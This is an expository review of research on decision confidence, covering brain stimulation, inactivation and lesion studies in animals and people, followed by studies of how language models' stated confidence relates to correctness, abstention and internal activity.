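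Two monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. Between 0% and 51% of the dots moved together, and the display lasted 0.27 seconds on average. On a random half of trials, the monkey could then take a sure bet, which gave between 64% and 82% of the reward for a correct choice. An error brought no reward and a delay of 5 to 6 seconds. If we ignore the delay, a monkey offered 80% of the full reward should take the sure bet whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. The monkey couldn't know whether it would be offered the sure bet until at least half a second after the dots disappeared, so it had good reason to decide on a direction in every trial.

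The researchers stimulated 63 sites, with the current on during half of the trials. Rewards still depended on the real motion. With the current on, the monkeys took the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction and more often when the dots moved the other way. On average, they didn't take it more often, as they might have if the current had simply confused them.

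In the model Fetsch and colleagues fitted, the current had about the same effect as making a further 11% of the dots move in the preferred direction. If the stimulated neurons prefer rightward motion and 11% of the dots are moving left, the real and artificial evidence should roughly cancel out. The monkey should then choose each direction about equally often and take the sure bet about as often as it normally does with random motion. The size of the shift varied a lot from site to site, but the shifts in choices and in sure bets had a correlation of 0.87.

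In a more demanding test of the model, the researchers estimated the effect of the current from the sure bets alone and used it to predict which directions the monkeys would choose on stimulated trials. The predictions fitted well without any change in how the model converts evidence into confidence. The monkeys were more accurate when they had turned down a sure bet than when none was offered, as in Kiani and Shadlen's recording study. This was still true with the current on, so the monkeys could evidently still judge which decisions to trust.

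Two control experiments support this interpretation. In 42 sessions without stimulation, the researchers added real motion to the display on half of the trials, and choices and sure bets shifted much as they had with stimulation. At eight sites, they used a current of 75 microamperes, strong enough to activate neurons with many different preferences, instead of the usual 5 to 10. The monkeys' judgements became less accurate and they took the sure bet on 49% of trials instead of 45%, so the task could detect a general loss of confidence.

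The results show that confidence depends causally on the evidence in MT and MST, but they don't rule out a separate stage for computing confidence. These areas come early in the pathway, so changing their activity would also affect any later region that evaluates the decision. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation studies, points out that a direct test of the proposed mechanism would require stimulating MT while recording from LIP, where Kiani and Shadlen had found decision signals.

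### When noise raises confidence

Stimulation also made the monkeys' choices 17% less sensitive to the motion. Yet when the motion was most ambiguous, the monkeys took the sure bet slightly less often, as if they had become more confident. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen suggest in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision* that the current adds noise the brain doesn't account for, which would explain both effects.

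Noise pushes more of the evidence away from zero, so a monkey that keeps the same rule for taking the sure bet will take it less often, even though its information is worse.

Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues found a similar effect in people (*Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy but increases decision confidence*, 2012). They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head induce small currents in the brain. Pulses over the visual cortex made people's judgements less accurate but more confident.

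These are the clearest cases in which an intervention made internal information less precise and confidence rose instead of falling. Confidence depended causally on the evidence but did not track the added uncertainty. This may be an unfair test of everyday confidence, because people are used to dim light but not to magnetic pulses. If the brain estimates its noise from familiar signs, such as low contrast, it would have no such sign of the noise added by a coil or an electrode.

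### Silencing the same neurons

Stimulation shows that activity in a brain area can change confidence, whereas silencing the area tests whether confidence normally depends on it. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a light-sensitive protein to reduce the activity of MT neurons with a red laser. Two monkeys did the same sure-bet task over 23 sessions.

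The effects were small and appeared only when the laser reduced local activity by more than about 45%. On those trials, choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1% of the dots, and sure bets shifted by 2.9%. Both shifts were significant and opposite to those caused by electrical stimulation, as expected if MT supplies evidence for both choice and confidence.

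The effects then faded, although the laser kept working. In the ten longest sessions, choices shifted by 3.5% and sure bets by 3.8% during the first 500 trials, but neither shifted detectably after that. Even early in a session, the laser had no clear effect when the display lasted longer than about a third of a second. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later brain areas somehow detect that the silenced neurons are unreliable and rely on other sources of motion information. Learning from rewards is an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys earned slightly more on laser trials than on others.

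If the brain can compensate within a fraction of a second, a region may contribute to confidence even though silencing it has no visible effect. The effect on sure bets also faded sooner than the effect on choices and briefly seemed to reverse. These differences hint that choice and confidence might partly separate at this early stage, but they weren't significant.

### Waiting after a decision

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region much further from the senses. Rats chose the stronger of two odours, as in Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues' recordings, and waited for a drop of water, which came 0.5 to 8 seconds after a correct choice. The researchers withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long the rats would wait. They also worked out how long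 the rats should wait.

Let C be the rat's confidence and τ the time constant of the reward delays, here 1.5 seconds. If the rat has waited for a time t without a reward, the rate at which it can expect one is

$$r(t) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{C\,e^{-t/\tau}}{1 - C + C\,e^{-t/\tau}}$$

This rate falls over time, because the longer the rat waits in vain, the more likely it is that its choice was wrong. The rat should leave when the rate drops below κ, the rate at which it could earn rewards by starting new trials. Solving for that moment gives the best waiting time:

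$$T = \tau \ln\frac{C}{1-C} + \tau \ln\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}$$

If the rat could earn a reward every 7.5 seconds elsewhere, it should wait 5.4 seconds when it is 90% confident and 2.7 seconds when it is 60% confident. Under the same formula, a change in motivation would change both waits by the same amount. For example, if the rat could earn rewards elsewhere only half as fast, it should wait 1.2 seconds longer in both cases. Average waiting time would rise, but waiting time would distinguish right from wrong choices just as accurately as before.

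The researchers tested ten rats and implanted tubes in nine of them to deliver muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The main analysis covers only the four rats whose tubes had all reached the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex. With the drug, these rats judged the odours as accurately as before. Their average waiting time as a group was also unchanged, though it changed in one rat. But they waited less than usual after correct choices and longer than usual after errors, so their waiting times predicted less well whether they were right.

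In two rats, misplaced tubes also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the drug made the rats' choices less accurate. In three others, the tubes lay too far to the side, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting. The groups are small, but the contrast suggests that the drug's effect on confidence depended on where it acted.

The rats chose as accurately as before, so the evidence used for the choice must have survived. But it no longer influenced how long they waited. A general loss of patience can't explain this, because it would have shortened the waits after errors too. The rats may still have had normal confidence, however, and been unable to turn it into an expectation of reward. Lak and colleagues think the regions that make the choice probably also compute confidence and pass it on to the orbitofrontal cortex.

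If so, the rat and monkey results are compatible. Changing the evidence in monkey MT affects both choice and confidence because both depend on it, while silencing the rat orbitofrontal cortex disrupts a later step that only the confidence report requires.

*Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* shows why the pattern of waiting times matters more than their average as evidence about confidence. Rats judged visual stimuli and waited for rewards while the researchers silenced one of two brain regions with a drug that acts on engineered receptors. Silencing the amygdala made the rats wait less overall, which could reflect impatience rather than a change in confidence. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made their waiting times insensitive to stimulus features that normally affect confidence, which suggests that confidence no longer influenced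 how long they waited.

### More opting out

A change in average confidence is harder to interpret. Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, studied the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus strongly connected to visual cortex. Monkeys categorised moving dots and could opt out for a smaller, safe reward. Pulvinar neurons responded less strongly before the monkeys opted out. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but categorised the dots as well as before.

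The monkeys may have become less confident, but Lak and colleagues object that they may instead have become less willing to take risks or less attentive. Reduced attention should also lower accuracy, so it fits less well unless the drop was too small to detect. Reduced willingness to take risks is a more serious alternative because it would leave accuracy unchanged.

*Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making* (2013) adds to this concern. It found that silencing the pulvinar on one side made monkeys favour targets on that side when both sides offered the same reward. Placing a larger reward on the neglected side reduced the bias. The pulvinar thus seems to influence how attractive a target is, and the opt-out is also a target. One could test the two explanations by checking whether opting out still improves the monkeys' accuracy as much as it did before the silencing. Monkeys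 that had only become more cautious should still opt out on the trials where they were most likely to be wrong.

### Confidence in memories

Miyamoto and colleagues avoided the main weakness of opt-outs by having monkeys bet on memory judgements they had already made. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), monkeys saw a list of pictures, judged whether a test picture had been on it, and then chose a risky or a safe bet. The risky bet earned a larger reward than the safe one if the judgement was right and no reward if it was wrong. Brain scans linked good betting on older memories to area 9 of the prefrontal cortex, and good betting on recent memories to another prefrontal region, in area 6.

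The researchers then silenced each region in turn. Silencing the first made the monkeys bet worse on older memories, and silencing the second made them bet worse on recent ones. Silencing either region did not make them worse at recognising pictures. These results are hard to explain by a change in attitude to risk or a poorer grasp of the betting rules, since either should affect bets on both kinds of memory.

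*Reversible silencing of the frontopolar cortex selectively impairs metacognitive judgment on non-experience in primates* (2018), by Miyamoto and colleagues, found a third kind of selective effect. Silencing the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, made monkeys bet worse on their judgements about new pictures, but did not affect their recognition or their bets on pictures they had seen. Judging that something is new may require a different kind of evaluation, because there is no memory whose strength can be assessed.

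These studies come closer than Koriat's behavioural experiments to isolating the step between a memory and confidence in it. They don't show whether that step depends directly on the strength of the memory or infers it from cues such as ease of recognition, because silencing the region responsible would have the same effect in either case.

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* measured confidence by waiting time instead of bets, for both perceptual and memory decisions. After choosing a picture, the monkey had to keep pressing it for an unpredictable time, between about 5 and 11 seconds, to get its reward. Single magnetic pulses over part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, weakened the link between waiting time and accuracy without affecting accuracy.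 The effect depended on when the pulse arrived. This is evidence against a lasting change in mood or motivation, which wouldn't depend on a fraction-of-a-second difference in timing.

### People with brain damage

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients who had damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex with 11 who had temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. All of them rated their confidence during a visual task and a memory task. The prefrontal patients performed as well as the others on the visual task, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The study found no such deficit in the memory task.

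The memory task is an important control because a patient who used the rating scale carelessly, or didn't understand it, should rate confidence poorly in both tasks. With only seven patients, though, a moderate deficit in the memory task could have gone unnoticed. Lesions also rarely stop at the edge of one region, and the brain has had time to reorganise, so they are weaker evidence of exactly where a computation takes place than temporary inactivation is.

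*Causal evidence for mnemonic metacognition in human precuneus* (Ye et al., 2018) found the opposite pattern in healthy people. Magnetic pulses to a different region, the precuneus on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy in judging the order of remembered events, but not in a visual task. Together, the two studies suggest that confidence in memory and confidence in perception rely on partly different regions. Neither study compared two kinds of memory, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that the same people tend to judge both kinds well.

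In *Dissociation between memory accuracy and memory confidence following bilateral parietal lesions*, Simons and colleagues (2010) studied patients with damage to both parietal lobes. In three experiments, the patients were as good as healthy people at recalling the circumstances in which they had encountered something, but they were less confident in their answers. The study included very few patients because such damage is rare.

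Simons and colleagues raise the possibility that the parietal lobe contributes to the experience of vivid remembering. If so, the patients had lost a cue that healthy people use to judge their memories. But their low average confidence could also come from a stricter criterion for reporting high confidence, since people who know their brain is damaged have reason to distrust their memory. The result shows that confidence does not automatically follow accuracy, but it is less clear that the damage changed an internal uncertainty signal.

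### Blindsight

People with damage to the primary visual cortex can lose conscious vision in part of the visual field and still respond correctly to some of what appears there, a condition called blindsight. They often say that they are guessing. *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, 2007) tested whether one patient, GY, would bet as if he were guessing. GY said whether a stimulus had appeared in his blind field and then placed a small or large bet on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time but placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers.

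GY seemed to bet too little. If a correct answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, someone who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 40p for every pound they bet, so they should always bet as much as possible. Persaud and colleagues concluded that GY bet poorly because he wasn't aware of the information behind his answers.

Schurger and Sher (2008) object in *Awareness, loss aversion, and post-decision wagering* that people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. If a loss feels 2.5 times as bad as an equal gain feels good, a one-pound bet with a 70% chance of winning has an average value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.5, or −0.05. The small bet is then better, even for someone who knows exactly how likely they are to be right. Dienes and Seth (2010), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, found that risk aversion affected people's bets in another task, and proposed a form of gambling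 in which people have nothing to lose.

Caution can't easily explain the whole result. When the researchers made stimuli in GY's sighted field so faint that he was about as accurate as in his blind field, he bet much more sensibly, though he presumably disliked losing money just as much. Something about the information from his blind field must have made him trust it less.

*A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* (Ko and Lau, 2012) proposes that the brain damage in blindsight weakens both the signal and the noise, but the patient keeps applying a criterion that suited healthy vision. Suppose a stimulus in the sighted field produces evidence that averages 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the person is confident if the evidence exceeds 1.5. They will be confident 31% of the time. If the average and the noise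 are both half as large in the blind field, the person could still distinguish signal from noise equally well with a suitable criterion, but the evidence exceeds 1.5 only 2% of the time. On this account, the person can still report confidence, but uses a criterion that is too high for the weakened evidence.

This is the reverse of the cases in which added noise raised confidence, but the explanation is the same: the strength of the evidence changes, and the brain fails to adjust its estimate of how reliable evidence of that strength is. A blindsight patient's report can therefore be a poor guide to how precise the patient's information is, even if it tracks the strength of the internal evidence perfectly.

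### Training people to change their own brain activity

In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese and colleagues (2016) tried to alter the brain's confidence signal directly. They first trained a decoder to tell high from low confidence in scans of frontal and parietal regions. Ten people in the scanner then tried to make a disc on a screen grow, earning more money for a larger disc. They didn't know that its size depended on how closely their brain activity matched the decoder's pattern for high confidence or, in other sessions, low confidence.

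People were more confident in a visual task after practising the high-confidence pattern and less confident after practising the low-confidence pattern, but their accuracy didn't change. Because the same people trained in both directions, a general effect of practice or of lying in a scanner can't explain the difference. Cortese and colleagues report that a simple change in how people used the rating scale didn't account for the results either.

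The study shows that people's confidence can change after they learn to produce brain activity associated with it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but neurofeedback is a less precise intervention than an electrode. People had to find some mental activity that made the disc grow, which may also have changed activity in other brain regions. For example, they might have learned to enter a bolder or more doubtful state of mind, which could shift confidence in every decision without changing the brain's estimate of how reliable its evidence is.

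### Stimulating the wrong response

The second-order account proposes that people use information about their own actions to judge their decisions. If so, interfering with an action signal should affect confidence. Fleming and colleagues (2015), in *Action-specific disruption of perceptual confidence*, applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. People made a visual choice by pressing a key and then rated their confidence.

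Pulses over the brain area associated with the unchosen response made people less confident in their correct choices. The pulses reduced metacognitive sensitivity without reducing choice accuracy. The effect occurred even when the pulse came after the response, too late to affect the choice.

Perhaps the pulse made people feel they had almost pressed the other key, and they took that as a sign of doubt. Even then, something other than visual evidence would have changed their confidence, which contradicts the claim that confidence depends only on visual evidence. The result also favours the second-order account over models in which confidence comes only from the evidence for the choice. The experiment is more informative than the earlier findings on muscle activity because the researchers produced the motor signal themselves.

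### The dispute over prefrontal stimulation

The best-known attempt to change confidence by stimulating the human prefrontal cortex is *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness* (2010). Rounis and colleagues delivered rapid bursts of magnetic pulses, meant to reduce activity for some time afterwards, to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain in 20 people. The participants then saw a square and a diamond side by side, reported which was on the left and which was on the right, and rated how clearly they had seen them. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy constant.

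People rated the shapes as less clear after real stimulation than after sham stimulation. Their ratings were also worse at separating right from wrong answers, as measured by meta-d′. A stricter criterion alone shouldn't lower meta-d′, so the stimulation seemed to have damaged the information behind the ratings or people's use of it.

In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex does not impair metacognitive visual awareness* (2017), Bor and colleagues tried to replicate the finding. Their first experiment compared separate groups, including one that received real stimulation at a control site. Real stimulation is a better control than a sham because the pulses are noisy and can be unpleasant. Their second experiment compared the same people with and without prefrontal stimulation. Neither experiment showed a loss of metacognitive sensitivity.

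The argument is partly about which participants to include. Meta-d′ is unstable when someone gives nearly all their answers the same rating. Suppose a person makes 25 errors. Rating 13 of them "clear" instead of 12 changes the transformed score used in the calculation by 0.10, but rating two "clear" instead of one changes it by 0.35. Bor and colleagues excluded people whose data were unstable. When they put those people back, they found a significant impairment, but they considered that result invalid.

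In *On a "failed" attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation to prefrontal cortex*, Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) defend the original result, which Maniscalco helped produce. In their simulations, Bor and colleagues' rules for excluding people didn't reduce the rate of false positives, although that was the rules' purpose. They also argue that the design of the new experiments made a real effect harder to find. When they combined the positive and negative results in a Bayesian analysis, the evidence favoured an impairment.

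The exclusions could hide a real effect. Stimulation that makes people see less clearly might lead them to rate almost everything "unclear", so the people most affected could be the most likely to be left out. But an effect that appears only when the analysis includes unstable scores isn't strong evidence for a claim based on 20 people. Neither experiment measured how much the pulses changed activity in the prefrontal cortex, so we can't tell from the negative result whether the region is unnecessary or the stimulation didn't change its activity enough.

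Later studies support some prefrontal involvement but disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Distinguishing the roles of dorsolateral and anterior PFC in visual metacognition*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) delivered pulses while people were forming their confidence judgements. Stimulating the dorsolateral region lowered average confidence. Stimulating the anterior region, which is further forward, improved metacognitive sensitivity, but only in the second half of each block. They propose that the dorsolateral region passes on the strength of the sensory evidence, and that the anterior region combines it with other information to form the confidence judgement. If that other information was irrelevant, disrupting the anterior region could improve sensitivity.

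In *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (2020), Lapate and colleagues did find that stimulation impaired metacognitive sensitivity when people judged which way a face was turned, but not when they judged its expression. The result agrees with the original claim in only one of the two tasks.

Stimulation results alone are too inconsistent to show what the human prefrontal cortex contributes to confidence. The case for its involvement is stronger when they are combined with inactivation experiments in monkeys and studies of patients with anterior prefrontal damage, in which confidence also became less informative while accuracy was preserved. But even the combined evidence doesn't identify the region's role. Stimulating the anterior prefrontal cortex would change confidence reports whether it estimates uncertainty, adds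 irrelevant information to the estimate, or does some of both.

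## Language models: stated confidence compared with correctness and behaviour

A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times without showing it its earlier answers, and can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. None of this is possible with a person. But a model learns from text written by people, so it might write "I'm 90% sure" because people often write that after similar answers, without estimating its own chance of being right.

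### Three measures from outside the model

The easiest measure to get is stated confidence, since it only requires asking the model how sure it is.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the answer probability is the probability of that letter. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens and often correct for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only measure that exists without anyone asking the model for it or interpreting its behaviour. However, users of many models have no access to it.

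Raw answer probabilities are often too extreme. Researchers can correct them by dividing the log-probabilities of the options by a constant, called the temperature, and converting the results back into probabilities. They choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 99% and splits the rest equally among the other three, a temperature of 5 reduces the 99% to 51%.

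Researchers measure agreement by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If eight out of ten answers have the same meaning, agreement is 80%. A model that answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia would score 100%, even though the capital is Canberra. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes how a model can answer consistently and still be wrong.

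The measures can rank differently depending on the score used. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared them on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models had answered, 28% of them correctly. Recalibrated stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement, mainly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution, a component of the Brier score that measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. It also had the better Brier score, 0.147, compared with 0.171 for stated confidence and 0.202 for a constant estimate of 28%.

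### Calibration since 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also judge fairly well whether their own proposed answers were true, and could learn to predict which questions they would be able to answer.

Developers now train most models further, to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude, partly from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, that this training makes calibration worse even when it improves accuracy. They also looked for calibration figures in developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They call this review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

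*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), an independent preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, like people. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This would happen if stated confidence changed too little with difficulty. For example, a model that always gives 80% confidence is overconfident by 30 points on a test where it gets half the answers right, and underconfident by 15 points where it gets 95% right. Consistent with this, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three older models was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

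### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a preprint by a single author at Google DeepMind, compares a model's reported confidence with both the correctness of its answer and what it does next. The design borrows from animal experiments such as Lak and colleagues' waiting task for rats.

The model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. In another call, it sees the question and its answer, but not its rating, and either commits to the answer, which supposedly goes to a user, or abstains by replying "I don't know". The model doesn't know about this choice when it gives its rating.

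Kumaran first tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without step-by-step reasoning. The models answered four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and harder, ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. The calibrated answer probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.65 for the confidence labels and about as low for numerical ratings.

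The labels predicted abstention much better. The table shows the AUROCs for the SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Labels, predicting correctness | Labels, predicting abstention | Answer probability, predicting correctness | Answer probability, predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
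| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both sets of questions, the confidence labels predicted abstention better than correctness in all eight combinations of model and test, by between 0.05 and 0.26. For answer probability, the same difference ranged from −0.06 to +0.14, with a median close to zero. However, GPT-4o's answer probability predicted its abstentions better than its labels did.

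All the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after correct ones, so they had some success in deciding when to abstain. Their abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. The standard request included the warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the labels still predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness.

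### Is abstention just low confidence?

A gap between the two AUROCs can arise even when stated confidence is exactly the probability of being correct, so the gap alone doesn't show that confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states confidence levels of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often and abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.67, because some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 60% are right.

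Kumaran tries to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence predictable from answer probability. He fits a straight line that predicts each rating from the answer probability and keeps the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted rating. He argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

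The part of the labels that answer probability couldn't explain predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The part of answer probability that the labels couldn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). The size of the labels' independent effect on abstention varied a lot. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's labels kept about 90% of their power to predict abstention after Kumaran removed the part that answer probability explained, while GPT-4o's kept only 17%. Controlling for question difficulty as well made little further difference.

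This is good evidence that stated confidence isn't just a noisier version of answer probability. But the argument that noise can't predict abstention holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. If a model abstains whenever a noisy estimate of correctness falls below a threshold, noise that lowers the estimate will also cause abstentions. When half the variation in the estimate is normally distributed noise and the model abstains half the time, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.50. Kumaran's results have the same pattern.

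In several combinations, the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, so answers with unexpectedly high ratings were more often wrong. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against the simple explanation, but the same result can occur if stated confidence and answer probability share something unrelated to correctness, because the straight line then removes too much.

The noise in this explanation would have to be a misjudgement that recurs whenever the model is given the same question and answer. A random slip in writing the rating wouldn't carry over to the decision, because the model rates and decides in separate calls. For example, a model might find a wrong answer plausible because it contains a familiar name, and so rate it highly and commit to it. Kumaran would call this "commit-readiness", but it could equally be a mistaken estimate of correctness. He accepts that an inaccurate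 estimate can still count as confidence.

So stated confidence reflects something stable that also guides the model's behaviour but is only loosely connected to whether the answer is right. The results don't show whether that something is an estimate of the model's own uncertainty.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran found the same gap in four models that reason step by step before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B. The models were given the two earlier tests and two harder ones, and were shown their own reasoning when they rated their confidence. Their confidence labels predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median gap of 0.16.

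Other explanations are harder to rule out here because answer probability is a poor measure of uncertainty in a reasoning model. The model has usually chosen its answer during its reasoning, so the probability of the final letter is close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran therefore interrupted the reasoning near its end on some tests and measured the probability there. Even so, in four of the seven combinations where he had both measures, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than answer probability did. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for answer probability. A residual left after removing such a weak measure could still contain plenty of information about correctness.

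### Activity inside Gemma

Kumaran also recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 just after the answer, at a position that earlier work had linked to producing stated confidence. He trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. In Gemma 4, the AUROC was 0.66 for correctness and 0.94 for abstention, even though the model hadn't yet been asked to commit or abstain. At the end of the question, before the answer, they were only 0.53 and 0.68. The decision to abstain thus depends largely on how the model processes the answer, not only on the question. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

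The difference between 0.66 and 0.94 is not very surprising, because even a model that made the best possible use of poor knowledge would show a large difference. The model's activity could in principle predict perfectly whether it abstains, since that depends entirely on the model and the text it sees. But whether an answer is right depends on the world, and no probe can find knowledge the model doesn't have.

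The more informative finding is that the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity. If the model abstained simply because its activity indicated a wrong answer, the directions would probably be more similar.

Kumaran used steering in Gemma 4 to test whether activity related to stated confidence affects the decision to commit to an answer or abstain. He subtracted the average activity for the 100 answers with the lowest confidence ratings from the average for the 100 with the highest. He then removed the part of the resulting direction shared with a similar direction for answer probability. He tested the effect of the remaining direction on 200 other questions by adding it to the model's activity, or subtracting it, just before the model committed or abstained.

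Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only 15% of the questions without steering. Steering along the part specific to answer probability also changed the abstention rate. Kumaran didn't try this in Gemma 3, where the two original directions were too similar to separate usefully.

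The steering result is causal evidence that activity associated with stated confidence can influence whether the model answers or abstains. It doesn't show that the confidence rating depends causally on internal uncertainty, because the experiment measured abstention rather than the rating, and nobody had shown that the steered direction represents uncertainty. The experiment also compared steering only with no steering. Adding random directions of the same size would show how specific the effect is to this direction.

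### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

Language models can seem resistant to changing an answer and then abandon it as soon as someone objects. *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) attributes this to one bias that inflates a model's confidence in its initial answer and another that gives too much weight to advice contradicting it. A 2025 preprint by the same lead authors, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, describes both biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

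The researchers gave a model advice and asked it to decide again, either showing or hiding its first answer. When the answer was hidden, the model had no memory of having chosen it, which is impossible to arrange with people. Any extra confidence when the answer was visible therefore came from the model seeing its own choice.

The bias in how models use advice departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 80% confident in one of them. An adviser who is right 70% of the time prefers the other. The model's odds of 4 to 1 should fall by a factor of 0.7/0.3, to about 1.7 to 1. That leaves it 63% confident in its original answer, so it should keep that answer. A model that gives the advice too much weight may drop below 50% confidence and switch.

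Being more confident after seeing one's own choice can be reasonable. In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, a person's choice is evidence about the stimulus because it came from a sample of evidence that is no longer fully available. But a language model can still read the whole question, so its earlier answer should usually give it little information that it couldn't work out again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user, which is also hard to justify in this way.

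These biases are strong evidence that confidence reports do not depend exclusively on internal uncertainty, since confidence changes with who appears to have given the answer. They may also have affected the ratings in Kumaran's single-author study, where the prompt labelled each answer "Your previous answer" both when the model rated its confidence and when it decided whether to commit. Having the model rate the same answers labelled as someone else's would show how much of the link between rating and commitment comes from the label.

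### Asking for confidence in different ways

If stated confidence depended only on a model's uncertainty about an answer, the model should rank its answers by confidence in roughly the same order however it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by giving five Qwen2.5 models 500 questions from each of six sets. The models expressed their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, or by choosing to answer or pass. When they could pass, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing.

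Before the study, Ghosh and colleagues decided to count rank correlations of at least 0.60 as agreement. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. The formats differ in more than wording, so the results don't show how much a small change in wording would matter.

The correlations are low partly because the models stated a confidence of 90% or higher in 87% of cases, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Their stated confidence was also inconsistent with their decisions to answer or pass. Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being correct earns an average of p − 2(1 − p) points by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. But the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90%.

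These models are small and old, with at most 7 billion parameters, but Kumaran's data suggest that larger ones are only somewhat more consistent. Across his four non-reasoning models, the correlation between labels and numbers ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA and from 0.03 to 0.46 on MMLU-Pro. All of these correlations are below the level that Ghosh and colleagues required.

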